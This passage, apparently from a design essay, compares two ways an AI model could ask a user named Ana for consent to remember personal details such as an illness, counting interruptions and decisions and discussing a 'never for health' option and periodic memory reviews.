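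| September | 1 request: "looks for reassurance" | 1 review: two kept facts and the proposed conclusion |
| November, holiday ideas | 1 request: the dates she has off | None |
| Total | 8 requests | 3 requests |

The first design interrupts her about once a month, which is bearable. But she answers six of the eight requests while trying to finish a message. In September the assistant asks whether it may remember that she looks for reassurance, without listing what gave it that idea.

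The second design interrupts her less but saves her only one decision, seven instead of eight. She makes four on the first day, one about the illness, and two in the review, where she confirms the two facts and rejects the conclusion. She makes six of them when she isn't in the middle of writing something, and the review shows her the conclusion next to the messages it was based on. The rule about other people also keeps her sister out of the memory, though her sister never had a say in it.

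If Ana answers "no" when asked whether the assistant may remember her illness, it still has to keep a record of the illness, or it will ask again when she writes to her manager. The box therefore needs a third answer, "never for health", which sets a rule for all health information. Ana chooses it, and in November she has to mention that she tires easily if she wants short days.

If the system misses the illness in March, as FENCE's model missed nearly a fifth of the labels in its test, it will store the illness without asking. Ana will find it in September if she reads the review. If she closes the review unread, the assistant should drop the proposed conclusion, since she hasn't agreed to it, and let the illness expire. The dispute with the landlord can wait for the next review.
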